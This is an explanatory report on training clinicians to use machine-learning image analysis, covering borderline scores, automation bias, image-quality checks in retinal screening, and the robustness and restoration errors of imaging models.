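# Training clinicians to use machine-learning image analysis: borderline cases, imperfect images and misplaced trust

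## What imaging tools show a clinician, and the terms needed to read it

Software now analyses many medical images before a clinician reads them. Developers train a statistical model on past images with known diagnoses, and the model then rates new images for signs of disease. In this report, a "tool" is software of this kind that shows its result to a clinician. The "output" is that result, in any form, and the "reader" is the clinician who interprets the image, whether a radiologist, an eye doctor or a nurse with an ultrasound probe. Radiology has by far the most tools, and within radiology, mammography (X-ray examination of the breast) has used them the longest, so the first example is a mammogram.

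### From the image to the decision

A woman without symptoms attends a breast screening clinic. A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast, and the four images go to both the reader's workstation and the tool. The tool's model converts the pixel values into scores, which are higher when the model rates cancer as more likely. It may score single regions, the whole examination, or both.

The tool raises an alert when a score is at or above a threshold, which the manufacturer or the clinic sets. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60, the tool raises an alert for a woman with a score of 61 but not for one with a score of 59, although their images may look almost the same. Both are borderline cases, a term that also covers images on which the model is uncertain or experts disagree. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alerts, and raising it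 does the reverse.

The screen may show an outline around a suspicious spot, the score, a category such as "low" or "high", or a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. Often it shows nothing, which is also an output because it means the score fell below the threshold.

The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests or return her to routine screening. The reader can consider information the model may never have received, such as symptoms, family history or a scar from earlier surgery.

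### Where the output enters the reading

A score's effect depends on when the reader sees it. In the simplest arrangement, the score is on the screen when the reader first looks at the image. This is quick, but the reader never forms an opinion without the score.

A clinic can instead hold the output back until someone has recorded a first opinion, then use it to check for oversights. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* notes that two people read each mammogram in Europe and one in the United States, which makes this easier to arrange in European screening programmes. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a commercial tool used after two human readers in routine screening. When both readers had decided against recall but the tool flagged the examination, an arbitrator looked again. *Human–AI interaction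 and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, reports that this found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls. Of the extra cancers, 83.3% were invasive and 47.0% measured 10 mm or less.

The review also describes a way to reduce readers' workload, which researchers simulated in 2023 on more than 280,000 past mammograms. The tool replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, and a second person read the mammogram only when the tool and the first reader disagreed. This cut second human readings by up to 87% while screening performance held steady. But the simulation reused decisions that readers had already made, so it could not test whether people read differently once they know that software is the only check on them.

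Tools can also sort the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a reader. The output may be only a flag or a higher place in the queue. In a 2019 simulation that the review cites, sorting cut the average delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7. A 2021 simulation cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. Without safeguards, though, the longest waits could grow, because a sick patient whom the tool fails to flag drops behind everyone it does flag. The gain was smaller in a 2023 study of real use, in which a hospital sorted CT scans for blood clots in the lungs and the average time to report a positive scan fell from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. The comparison only hints that simulations overstate the benefit, because the diseases and hospitals differ.

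Finally, a tool can decide alone. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, names LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) as the first autonomous diagnostic system. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A tool can also decide only some cases, for example by clearing the plainly normal X-rays and leaving the rest to people. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* holds that such a system must send every borderline or ambiguous examination to an expert.

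The usual argument for keeping a clinician involved is that people and tools make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. Radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses. That benefit depends on clinicians knowing when to overrule the tool, and the measures below show how hard that is.

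### Measuring a tool's errors

To count errors, researchers compare the judgments of readers and tools with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. A biopsy can provide that diagnosis for a woman with a suspicious finding. When the clinic sends a woman home, researchers usually rely on follow-up and count her as healthy if no cancer appears within a set period.

The length of that period matters because some cancers are already faintly visible on images taken before they are diagnosed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* cites an estimate that readers looking back at images from an earlier round can find 22% of the cancers that screening failed to detect. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of about 50% for cancers that mammography detected. If follow-up ends before such a cancer is diagnosed,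 an alert on the earlier image counts as a false alarm rather than an early detection.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a tool or reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative. Both are averages, so they can hide poor performance on some kinds of cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the sensitivity of ordinary reading falls in breasts with much dense tissue, which can mask a tumour.

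Both figures also change with the threshold. To compare performance across all thresholds, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. The area under their curve rose from 0.882 without a tool to 0.916 with one. Readers apply thresholds too, and when the researchers counted a suspicion score of 3 or more on the standard five-point scale as positive, the tool raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

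A reader at the screen needs to know how likely this woman is to have cancer, given that the tool has or has not raised an alert. Predictive values show this, unlike the figures above. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are. Both depend on how common the disease is.

In an invented but realistic screening round, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The tool flags 51 of the 60 cancers (85%) and misses 9. It also flags 994 of the 9,940 women without cancer (10%).

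| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 51 | 994 | 1,045 |
| No alert | 9 | 8,946 | 8,955 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,045 alerts, 51 are cancers, a positive predictive value of about 5%. Of the 8,955 negatives, 9 are cancers, about one in 1,000, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. Before the tool ran, each woman's chance of cancer was 0.6%. An alert raises that chance about eightfold, but only to about 5%.

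In a clinic for women with symptoms, where 600 in 10,000 have cancer, the same tool would raise 510 true alerts and 940 false ones, so about 35% of its alerts would be cancers. A reader who learned in one clinic how often an alert means cancer would misjudge alerts in the other.

A reader could make two opposite mistakes in response to the screening figures. Someone reading all 10,000 examinations at 50 a day would see about five alerts a day, with a true one roughly every four days. This reader would learn from experience that alerts are nearly always wrong, and could get into the habit of dismissing them. Dismissing every alert would be right 95% of the time, but it would lose the tool's help with all 51 cancers it found. Rejecting a correct output in this way is called under-trust.

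Readers learn the opposite lesson from images without an alert. A reader meets a cancer without an alert about once in 22 working days, and may not find out for months or years, when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Only the reader's own search can catch the nine cancers the tool missed, even though searching less carefully when there is no alert feels safe and almost always is. Relying on the missing alert in those nine cases is over-trust, which means following any wrong output. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the underlying tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Whether readers trust the tool too much or too little, their overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they use it.

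Most scores are not probabilities, but a reader who sees 85 out of 100 on the display may take it for an 85% chance of cancer. A score works as a probability only if someone has calibrated it to match observed frequencies. Among cases to which a calibrated tool assigns 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. Probabilities that were accurate in the clinic for women with symptoms would generally be too high in screening.

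### How many tools there are, and how much clinics use them

The closest thing to an official count is the *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorises medical devices for sale in the United States. The list held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Radiology accounted for 135 of the 181 entries with decisions in the first half of 2026. In *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, Golshani and Joseph (2026) counted 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025. The growth is recent, with an average of 1.8 authorisations a year between 1995 and 2014 and 331 in 2025. Totals for the same date vary slightly between counts, partly because the FDA adds older decisions later.

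The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also covers devices outside this report's subject. The entries for September 2025 include MRI scanners and a system for spine surgery, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* finds that a substantial share of authorisations now concerns AI inside imaging equipment. The number of tools that mark or score an image for a reader must therefore be well below 1,614.

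An authorisation is permission to sell, and the list does not show how many devices are in use. According to a mid-2024 trade report quoted by IntuitionLabs, the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, had assigned payment to only around ten of these devices. Hospitals can buy tools without such payments, so this figure does not measure use either, but it is a reason to doubt that all 1,614 authorised products are in daily use.

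Authorisation is also little evidence of how well people perform with a tool. Nearly all devices are authorised through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public documents of 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, on patients enrolled as the study went along, and only 56 (8%) had tests that included a human working with the software. Makers may have submitted more than the public summaries contain. Evidence on patients' health is even scarcer. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports a study of 1,357 devices, which found three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission.

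### The earlier generation: computer-aided detection

Software for reading mammograms has spread rapidly on thin evidence once before. In 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for screening mammograms. *Expanding Horizons* describes a laser scanner that turned the X-ray films into digital images and two algorithms that searched them in parallel. One looked for calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can accompany cancer, and required at least three bright spots above a set level. The other looked for masses with lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred cases, and it took about six minutes per four-view examination.

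Uptake of CAD stayed below 5% until Medicare began to pay more for mammograms read with it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. The higher payment was in place by 2002. Radiologists later used CAD for 74% of American mammograms, a level that *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* dates to 2008 and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* to 2010.

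The large studies came later. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that Fenton and colleagues followed community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists read less accurately with CAD. A 2011 study found more recalls with CAD, no gain in sensitivity, and cancers that were no smaller or earlier in stage. The best-known comparison, published in 2015, covered 271 radiologists and 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. It also found no benefit, and *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD. None of these studies found the improvement that had justified the payments, but CAD was not assigned at random in these studies of ordinary practice, so differences between clinics may explain part of the result.

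*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that in laboratory tests, on image sets with an unusually high share of cancers, CAD alone had found more cancers than radiologists did. The review attributes the later disappointment to false marks, of which commercial systems produced between one and two per examination. In the screening round above, that would mean 10,000 to 20,000 false marks for 60 cancers, or at least 160 for each cancer. Checking every mark carefully would have left a radiologist little time for other work.

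Current tools use deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns which image features matter. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* treats them as a different technology from CAD. It reports extra cancers found in routine screening, the kind of gain that the large CAD studies tested for and did not find. However, the working conditions differed as well as the software. In the AI programme, an arbitrator reviewed the tool's extra alerts after two people had read the images, whereas an American radiologist with CAD usually read alone.

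## Checking whether an image is good enough for the tool

The error rates in the screening example apply only to images like those used to measure them. A model will also score a blurred mammogram, or one that shows only half the breast. That score can be as high or low as one for a good image, and the reader gets no warning unless the developer has added a separate quality check. So before anyone considers the output, someone has to decide whether the image is good enough for the model to score correctly.

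Eye screening programmes call an image "ungradable" when a person or a tool judges it too poor for a reliable reading. Most of the evidence on such images comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to blood vessels at the back of the eye. Nurses and assistants often photograph the retina with no eye doctor on site, so a bad image can easily reach the tool without anyone noticing.

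### How a faulty image gets a confident score

The effect of blur is easiest to see in RetinaLyze, a retinal tool on sale since 2013. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) explain in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* that the software detects and counts red spots on the retina. The result is green for no spots, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey if the image is too poor. Blur can smear small spots until the software no longer detects them. If it misses every spot and the quality check doesn't reject the image, the result is green, the same as for a healthy eye.

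Poor exposure also hides signs of disease, because spots disappear into dark areas and glare washes out pale deposits. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce an earlier retinal model, gives poor focus, underexposure and overexposure as its examples of ungradable photographs. Other faults can imitate disease. Dirt on the lens may look like a spot. If a patient breathes during a CT scan for clots in the lungs, the movement can leave a dark patch in a vessel that looks like a clot, or blur a real one.

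Poor positioning can produce measurements that look plausible but are wrong. In ultrasound of the heart, the operator may angle the probe so that the image cuts off the tip of the main pumping chamber, which is called foreshortening. Tupu, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, note that this biases estimates of the chamber's volume and of the share of blood it pumps with each beat. A tool can trace the shortened chamber perfectly and still give the wrong volume. Poor positioning can also leave anatomy out of the image. If the radiographer has not drawn the breast far enough forward, a tumour near the chest wall may lie outside the mammogram, and a low score from the tool applies only to the tissue shown.

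Objects in the body can hide disease or mislead a model about whether it is present. A breast implant obscures the tissue around it, and metal causes bright streaks across a CT scan. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive also show a drain. A model trained on that archive may learn to raise its score when a drain is visible. It would then do well on patients who have already been treated and worse on new patients, who need the diagnosis.

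File compression, which makes an image file smaller to store or send, discards fine detail. Someone looking at the whole image may not notice, but the smallest calcifications on a mammogram and the earliest spots of retinopathy can be only a few pixels wide.

An image with none of these faults can still come from a camera, scanner or view on which nobody has tested the tool. Researchers call a difference between the training images and those in use "distribution shift". Tupu and colleagues warn that differences between manufacturers' ultrasound machines can degrade a model's performance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, adds that a wrongly labelled view will lead to a confident but wrong output.

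### Poor for a person and poor for the tool

An image that an expert can read may be unusable for the tool because of distribution shift. EyeArt, another retinal tool, needs two photographs of each eye, each covering 45 degrees. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), a pilot study in Oslo, the camera took much wider photographs, and the researchers had to crop them before EyeArt could analyse them. The software also could not process one eye alone, so if one eye was ungradable, the other could not be graded either. To avoid this, the researchers uploaded the same images for both eyes. That may be acceptable in a study, but in ordinary care it could give a patient a result for an eye that the tool never analysed.

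The opposite mismatch, in which the tool accepts an image that a human would reject, is more dangerous. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, studied a tool at a health centre in Punjab, India, in 2022. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that obscures the retina. The tool rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract, so it gave a result for all 21 eyes whose retinas the graders could not see properly.

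Whether an image is good enough also depends on what it is being used to judge. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), specialists graded 4,537 photographs and rejected 13.1% as unfit for judging retinopathy but 18.1% as unfit for judging swelling at the centre of the retina. Readers also disagree about which images are usable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

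*Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) has a rule that settles some of these disputes. A photograph is adequate if a grader can see disease that needs referral, however poor the image is otherwise. An obvious haemorrhage in a blurred photograph is enough reason to refer the patient, but failing to see one doesn't justify sending the patient home, whatever the tool shows.

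### A procedure for accepting an image

The person who takes the image should do the first check, because a retake is easiest while the patient is still in the room. A reader who sees the image later should repeat the first three steps.

1. Check that the tool supports this use. The manufacturer's instructions name the devices, views, patients and operators that the tool is meant for. Count the images too. IDx-DR, the autonomous retinal tool now called LumineticsCore, needs two photographs of each eye, while a competitor, RetCAD, accepts between one and eight. In *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025), missing images prevented analysis of 7.8% of patients with IDx-DR and 5.7% with RetCAD.

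2. Inspect the image at full size, against a written standard, before looking at the output. The 2019 standard for retinal photographs requires the whole optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and a fovea, the point of sharpest vision, at least two disc-widths from the edge. The fine vessels around the fovea must also be visible.

3. Read the quality flag, if the tool has one. A warning is a reason to stop, but the absence of a warning does not clear the image. As Elnaeem points out, an automatic quality meter cannot certify that a view is adequate for every diagnostic question.

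4. Correct the cause and retake the image. For the retina, this means cleaning the lens, darkening the room and waiting for the pupil to recover from the flash. At the Indian sites that Brant and colleagues studied, staff took up to three photographs per eye and then used drops to widen the pupil. Drops can make a large difference. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), which used a handheld camera and human graders, the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4%.

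5. If the retake fails, set the output aside and send the image to a human reader or the patient for another test. A patient with a dense cataract needs an eye examination, because more photographs will not help.

6. Record the reason. "Ungradable, cataract" tells the next clinician what to do, and a run of "ungradable, dark image" from one room suggests a fault in the camera or the lighting. Without a recorded reason, an untested patient can also end up in the files as a healthy one.

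### Strict and lenient gates

Many tools have a quality gate, a check that stops the model from giving a result for a poor image. A strict gate rejects many images to protect the accuracy of the remaining results, while a lenient one lets nearly every patient get a result.

The best-known account of a strict image-quality check comes from Thailand, where Google tried its retinal tool in 11 clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. Before the tool, nurses sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait ten weeks for an answer. The tool could in principle give one in ten minutes, and its accuracy in laboratory tests was above 90%.

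Google had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject images below a set standard. In the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blurs, dark areas, and lighting that varied from clinic to clinic.

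Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when the tool rejected a photograph in which they saw no disease. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. But when the tool worked, nurses could refer patients with disease much sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

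Observation and interviews are good evidence of why images failed and how the failures affected people, but they cannot show whether patients' sight was better or worse as a result. During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

Later deployments show how far apart gates can be.

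| Study | Tool and setting | Ungradable according to the tool | Ungradable according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brant and colleagues | Google's tool, 45 sites in India, 2019–2023 | 20.9% of photographs | 13.1% |
| Duggal and colleagues | Commercial tool, one health centre in India, 2022 | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% |
| Krogh and colleagues | RetinaLyze, ten general practices in Denmark, 2022–2023 | None | 18.6% of photographs |

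Google's gate remained strict in India, where it rejected 351 more photographs than the specialists did. The tool could not grade 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the gate to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own setting.

In a Danish study, the quality check did not reject any of the 62 poor photographs. Krogh and colleagues calculated the tool's accuracy with and without these photographs, and comparing the results shows that the tool called 58 of them healthy. Four of the 62 came from eyes with retinopathy, and the tool missed two of those. Overall sensitivity was 73.7% with the poor photographs and 80.0% without them, but the study had only 19 diseased eyes, so the difference could easily be chance. The tool, RetinaLyze, uses an older method than deep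 learning and detects only red spots, so a newer tool might do better on the same photographs.

The rate of ungradable images in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that IDx-DR could grade 96.1% of 900 patients in the trial behind its 2018 American authorisation, but staff could use eye drops when a first attempt failed. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of tools in clinical use, found ungradable rates from 3% to 24% in several studies. In another study, the tool rejected 36% of images, while the ophthalmologist rejected only 16%.

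A strict image-quality check causes little difficulty where a specialist can look at rejected images the same day, but it is a burden where rejection means the patient has to travel. Relaxing the check is safe only if someone else inspects the images.

### What happens to patients with ungradable images

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The images of 150 patients are ungradable, and 30 of those patients have the disease. Disease is more common in this group than among the rest, which is realistic for eye disease. The 2019 study of reader variability cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have some significant eye disease.

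The other 850 patients include 70 with the disease. At a sensitivity of 90%, the tool finds 63 of them and misses 7. The clinic's total out of the 100 then depends on what it does with the 150 patients. The table assumes that every referred patient attends and that the specialist makes no mistakes.

| What the clinic does with the 150 | Diseased patients found, out of 100 | Healthy patients referred only because of their image |
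|---|---|---|
| Refers them all | 93 | 120 |
| Sends them home | 63 | 0 |
| Retakes the images, succeeds with 100 patients (20 diseased) and refers the other 50 | 91 | 40 |
| Lets the tool score the poor images, and it finds half of the diseased patients | 78 | 0 |

Retaking the images finds two fewer diseased patients than referring everyone, because the tool misses two of the 20 whose new images it can grade. But 80 healthy people avoid a visit. The "half" in the last row comes from the four diseased eyes in the Danish study, so that row is only a guess at how a lenient gate might perform.

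If a study excludes the 150 patients with ungradable images, the tool detects 63 of the remaining 70 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 90%. That figure is the same whether a clinic refers the excluded patients or sends them home, even though a clinic that sends them home finds only 63% of the disease. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of tools for another retinal disease, warns that exclusion can inflate results in this way. Counting ungradable patients as positive raises sensitivity but can lower specificity. In the example, if the tool clears 90% of the 780 healthy patients with good images, specificity across all 900 healthy patients is 78%.

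Studies still commonly leave patients out of their accuracy figures. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026) began with 3,694 eyes in China. It excluded 198 because the patients had not completed the photographs and 104 because of poor image quality, so its accuracy figures cover 92% of the eyes. Brant and colleagues also calculated sensitivity on gradable photographs alone, but this omission is less serious because the Indian programme referred patients whose photographs the tool could not grade.

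Duggal and colleagues could confirm that only nine of the 64 patients referred by the health centre in Punjab had seen an ophthalmologist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Where attendance is this low, referral helps few patients, so a successful retake on the day is worth far more than the table suggests.

### Training the people who take the images

Duggal and colleagues gave the optometrists who took their photographs 15 days of training, which covered how to recognise a good image and when to take another. They also set up a dark room with sealed windows, where patients sat for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen. Over four and a half months, agreement between the tool and the graders on image quality rose from 0 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Duggal and colleagues attribute the rise to improving photography,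 but this is doubtful because the tool rejected only four eyes in the whole period. They report an overall kappa of 0.69 for quality, but their own counts give about 0.14.

In the Danish practices, staff watched instruction videos and practised under supervision shortly before seeing their first patient. The trainers taught them to judge image quality themselves, but also told them that the software would detect poor images. Some staff relied on the software and skipped their own check. The check was easy to skip because the camera showed each photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look at it properly. The lesson for trainers is to have staff practise on poor images that the tool has accepted.

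In ultrasound, the operator's skill matters even more, because the image depends on how someone holds the probe. Guidance software now shows beginners how to move it and rates the view as they go. In the study that supported the first American authorisation of such software, in 2020, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Elnaeem reports that experts found 98.8% of the scans adequate for judging the size and function of the main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% adequate for judging the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. Nurses who have learned to trust the guidance when imaging the chamber need to know that it is much less dependable for the vein.

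Later results are mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (2025), a trial in France and the United States, scans by novice nurses agreed closely with those of experts, even in patients with obesity or heart abnormalities. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* (2026) found that guidance from a different product improved one standard heart view for 10 experienced trainees but not for 14 novices, who had received a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of practice. Too little teaching may explain the novices' result, though the study was small and used only three volunteers as patients.

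The amount of training needed depends on the task. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound* (2026), nurses and medical students had five minutes of instruction, but they only had to find a gap between the ribs and record a clip once the picture was steady. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Point-of-Care Echocardiography* (2025) describes a programme to detect rheumatic heart disease in which users obtained diagnostic images in over 90% of cases after one day's training. According to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026), a review of guided scanning, most studies measure success by whether experts consider the images adequate. This is a fair test of the operator, but it doesn't show whether patients get the right diagnosis.

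Novices also need to know when to stop trying. In *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2025), an expert stepped in if a novice could not obtain usable views of the heart within five minutes. A clinic could set the same limit.

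## How models are adapted to poor-quality images

Staff cannot retake every image. A patient may be too ill to hold still, or a scanner may consistently produce images that differ from those the model was trained on. Developers therefore try to make models handle such images, or at least make the tool withhold its output when the model can't. These methods can fail without any sign on the screen.

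### Training on degraded images

The most direct method is to include poor images in the training data. Real ones with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, so developers also deliberately degrade good images. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tests a model on MRI scans degraded in eight ways, including blur that imitates patient movement, noise that imitates sensor noise, and file compression. Each is applied at five strengths, for a total of 40 test conditions. The researchers repeatedly saw two of the eight faults when they observed clinical work.

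Training then adjusts the model to make its average error over the whole mixture as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σ p(d) × E[ L( f_θ(d(x)), y ) ], summed over all degradations d

Here x is an image, y is its correct diagnosis, and f_θ is the model with adjustable settings θ. The degradation d may be blur, darkness or nothing, and p(d) is the share of training images that receive it. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images.

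Suppose 70% of the images are sharp, 20% blurred and 10% dark, with average losses of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50, giving a weighted average of 0.31. A change that cuts the loss on blurred images to 0.40 but raises it on sharp ones to 0.24 lowers the weighted average to 0.298. Training to minimise this average therefore leads to that change, although it makes the model slightly worse on the sharp images that most patients have.

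Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale. For half the photographs in each batch, one copy of the model received the clean image and a second copy received a blurred, noisy or low-resolution version. Training penalised the second copy whenever its grade, or its internal description of suspected lesions, differed from the first copy's. The researchers trained on five public datasets, tested on a sixth, and repeated this until each dataset had been used for testing.

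The table shows average agreement with the correct grades on three of the unseen datasets, measured by a form of kappa that weights large grading errors more heavily than small ones.

| Model | Original photographs | Blurred | Half resolution | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.583 |
| New model without the degradation training | 0.690 | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
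| New model with the degradation training | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.668 |

Training on degraded photographs almost eliminated the drop in scores caused by blur and low resolution, and scores on the original photographs also rose. But the test used the same three faults as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle glare or a cataract. Across all six datasets, the model gave the correct grade for only 62% of photographs.

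Training a model on medical images does not by itself protect it against noise. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) scores models on how well their outlines of organs and lesions overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. On images with a type of noise common in MRI, a general-purpose model scored 0.48 and a version adapted to medical images scored 0.12. A version that the researchers had also adapted to degraded images scored 0.69. These scores come from one dataset.

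Artificial changes can also destroy the signs that the model should learn. If heavy blur erases the only haemorrhage in a photograph, the photograph is still labelled "diseased", so the model learns to associate disease with an image that shows no sign of it. Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026) had only 162 prostate images for *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*. When they added stronger artificial variation to the training images, sensitivity on their test set fell from 57% to 38%. The difference was four cancers out of 21, so chance may explain much of it, but the extra variation did not help.

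It is still uncertain how well simulated faults represent real ones. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested language models that answer questions about medical images, and ranked them in much the same order on simulated faults as on 2,000 real poor-quality images. This supports using simulations to choose between models, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose on a clinic's own poor images. A clinician should ask the manufacturer which faults the tool was trained on, and whether anyone has tested it on real examples of the faults that occur locally.

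### Restoring the image before analysis

Developers can also repair the image instead of changing the model. They train a restoration network on pairs of images, one poor and one good, until it can turn the poor image into something close to the good one. In the clinic, the network processes each new image, and the result goes to the reader, the tool or both. Scanners use related networks to build CT images from a lower dose of radiation, or MRI images from fewer measurements, which shortens the MRI scan.

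Restoring poor-quality images can make a model more accurate. *A Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Learning for Ultra-Wide-Field Image Enhancement* (2025) describes a method that sharpens very wide-angle photographs of the retina and evens out their lighting. A model that graded retinopathy was 12.3% more accurate on the enhanced photographs than on the originals.

However, restoration cannot recover what the scanner never measured. In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) explain that infinitely many images fit the same incomplete set of MRI measurements. A network tends to produce a likely one, which may omit small or rare abnormalities because they are uncommon in the training data. In their knee scans, some restored images were too smooth to show thinned cartilage or a severe ligament sprain. The researchers therefore generate several different images that all fit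 the measurements, so that a doctor can see where the scan is ambiguous. An automatic detector found more of the known abnormalities on these sets of images, but the test did not involve clinicians.

A network can also add structures that do not exist. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sharpen CT images with a quarter of the normal resolution. In one restored image, a single loop of bowel became two, and elsewhere there was a plaque-like spot that was absent from the full-resolution scan. These false structures looked like anatomy, unlike streaks from a metal implant, which look like faults.

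Kc and colleagues searched for these faults automatically by comparing small patches of each restored image with the same patches of the full-resolution scan. Their method flagged 3.7% of patches when the images had the smooth finish used in training, and 6.5% when the same patient's scan had a sharper finish. A flag marks only a suspected fault, and the figures come from one patient. The method also needs the full-resolution scan, which a clinic that relies on restoration won't have.

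Standard quality measures are poor at detecting such errors because they average over the whole image. Mai (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calls this the "metric blind spot". If a brain scan has 5 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of one cubic millimetre each, a lesion of five cubic millimetres makes up one millionth of the voxels averaged. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), researchers inserted one small signal into heavily undersampled MRI data. The network's image appeared to show two signals, yet it scored better on the usual quality measures than an image made without the network.

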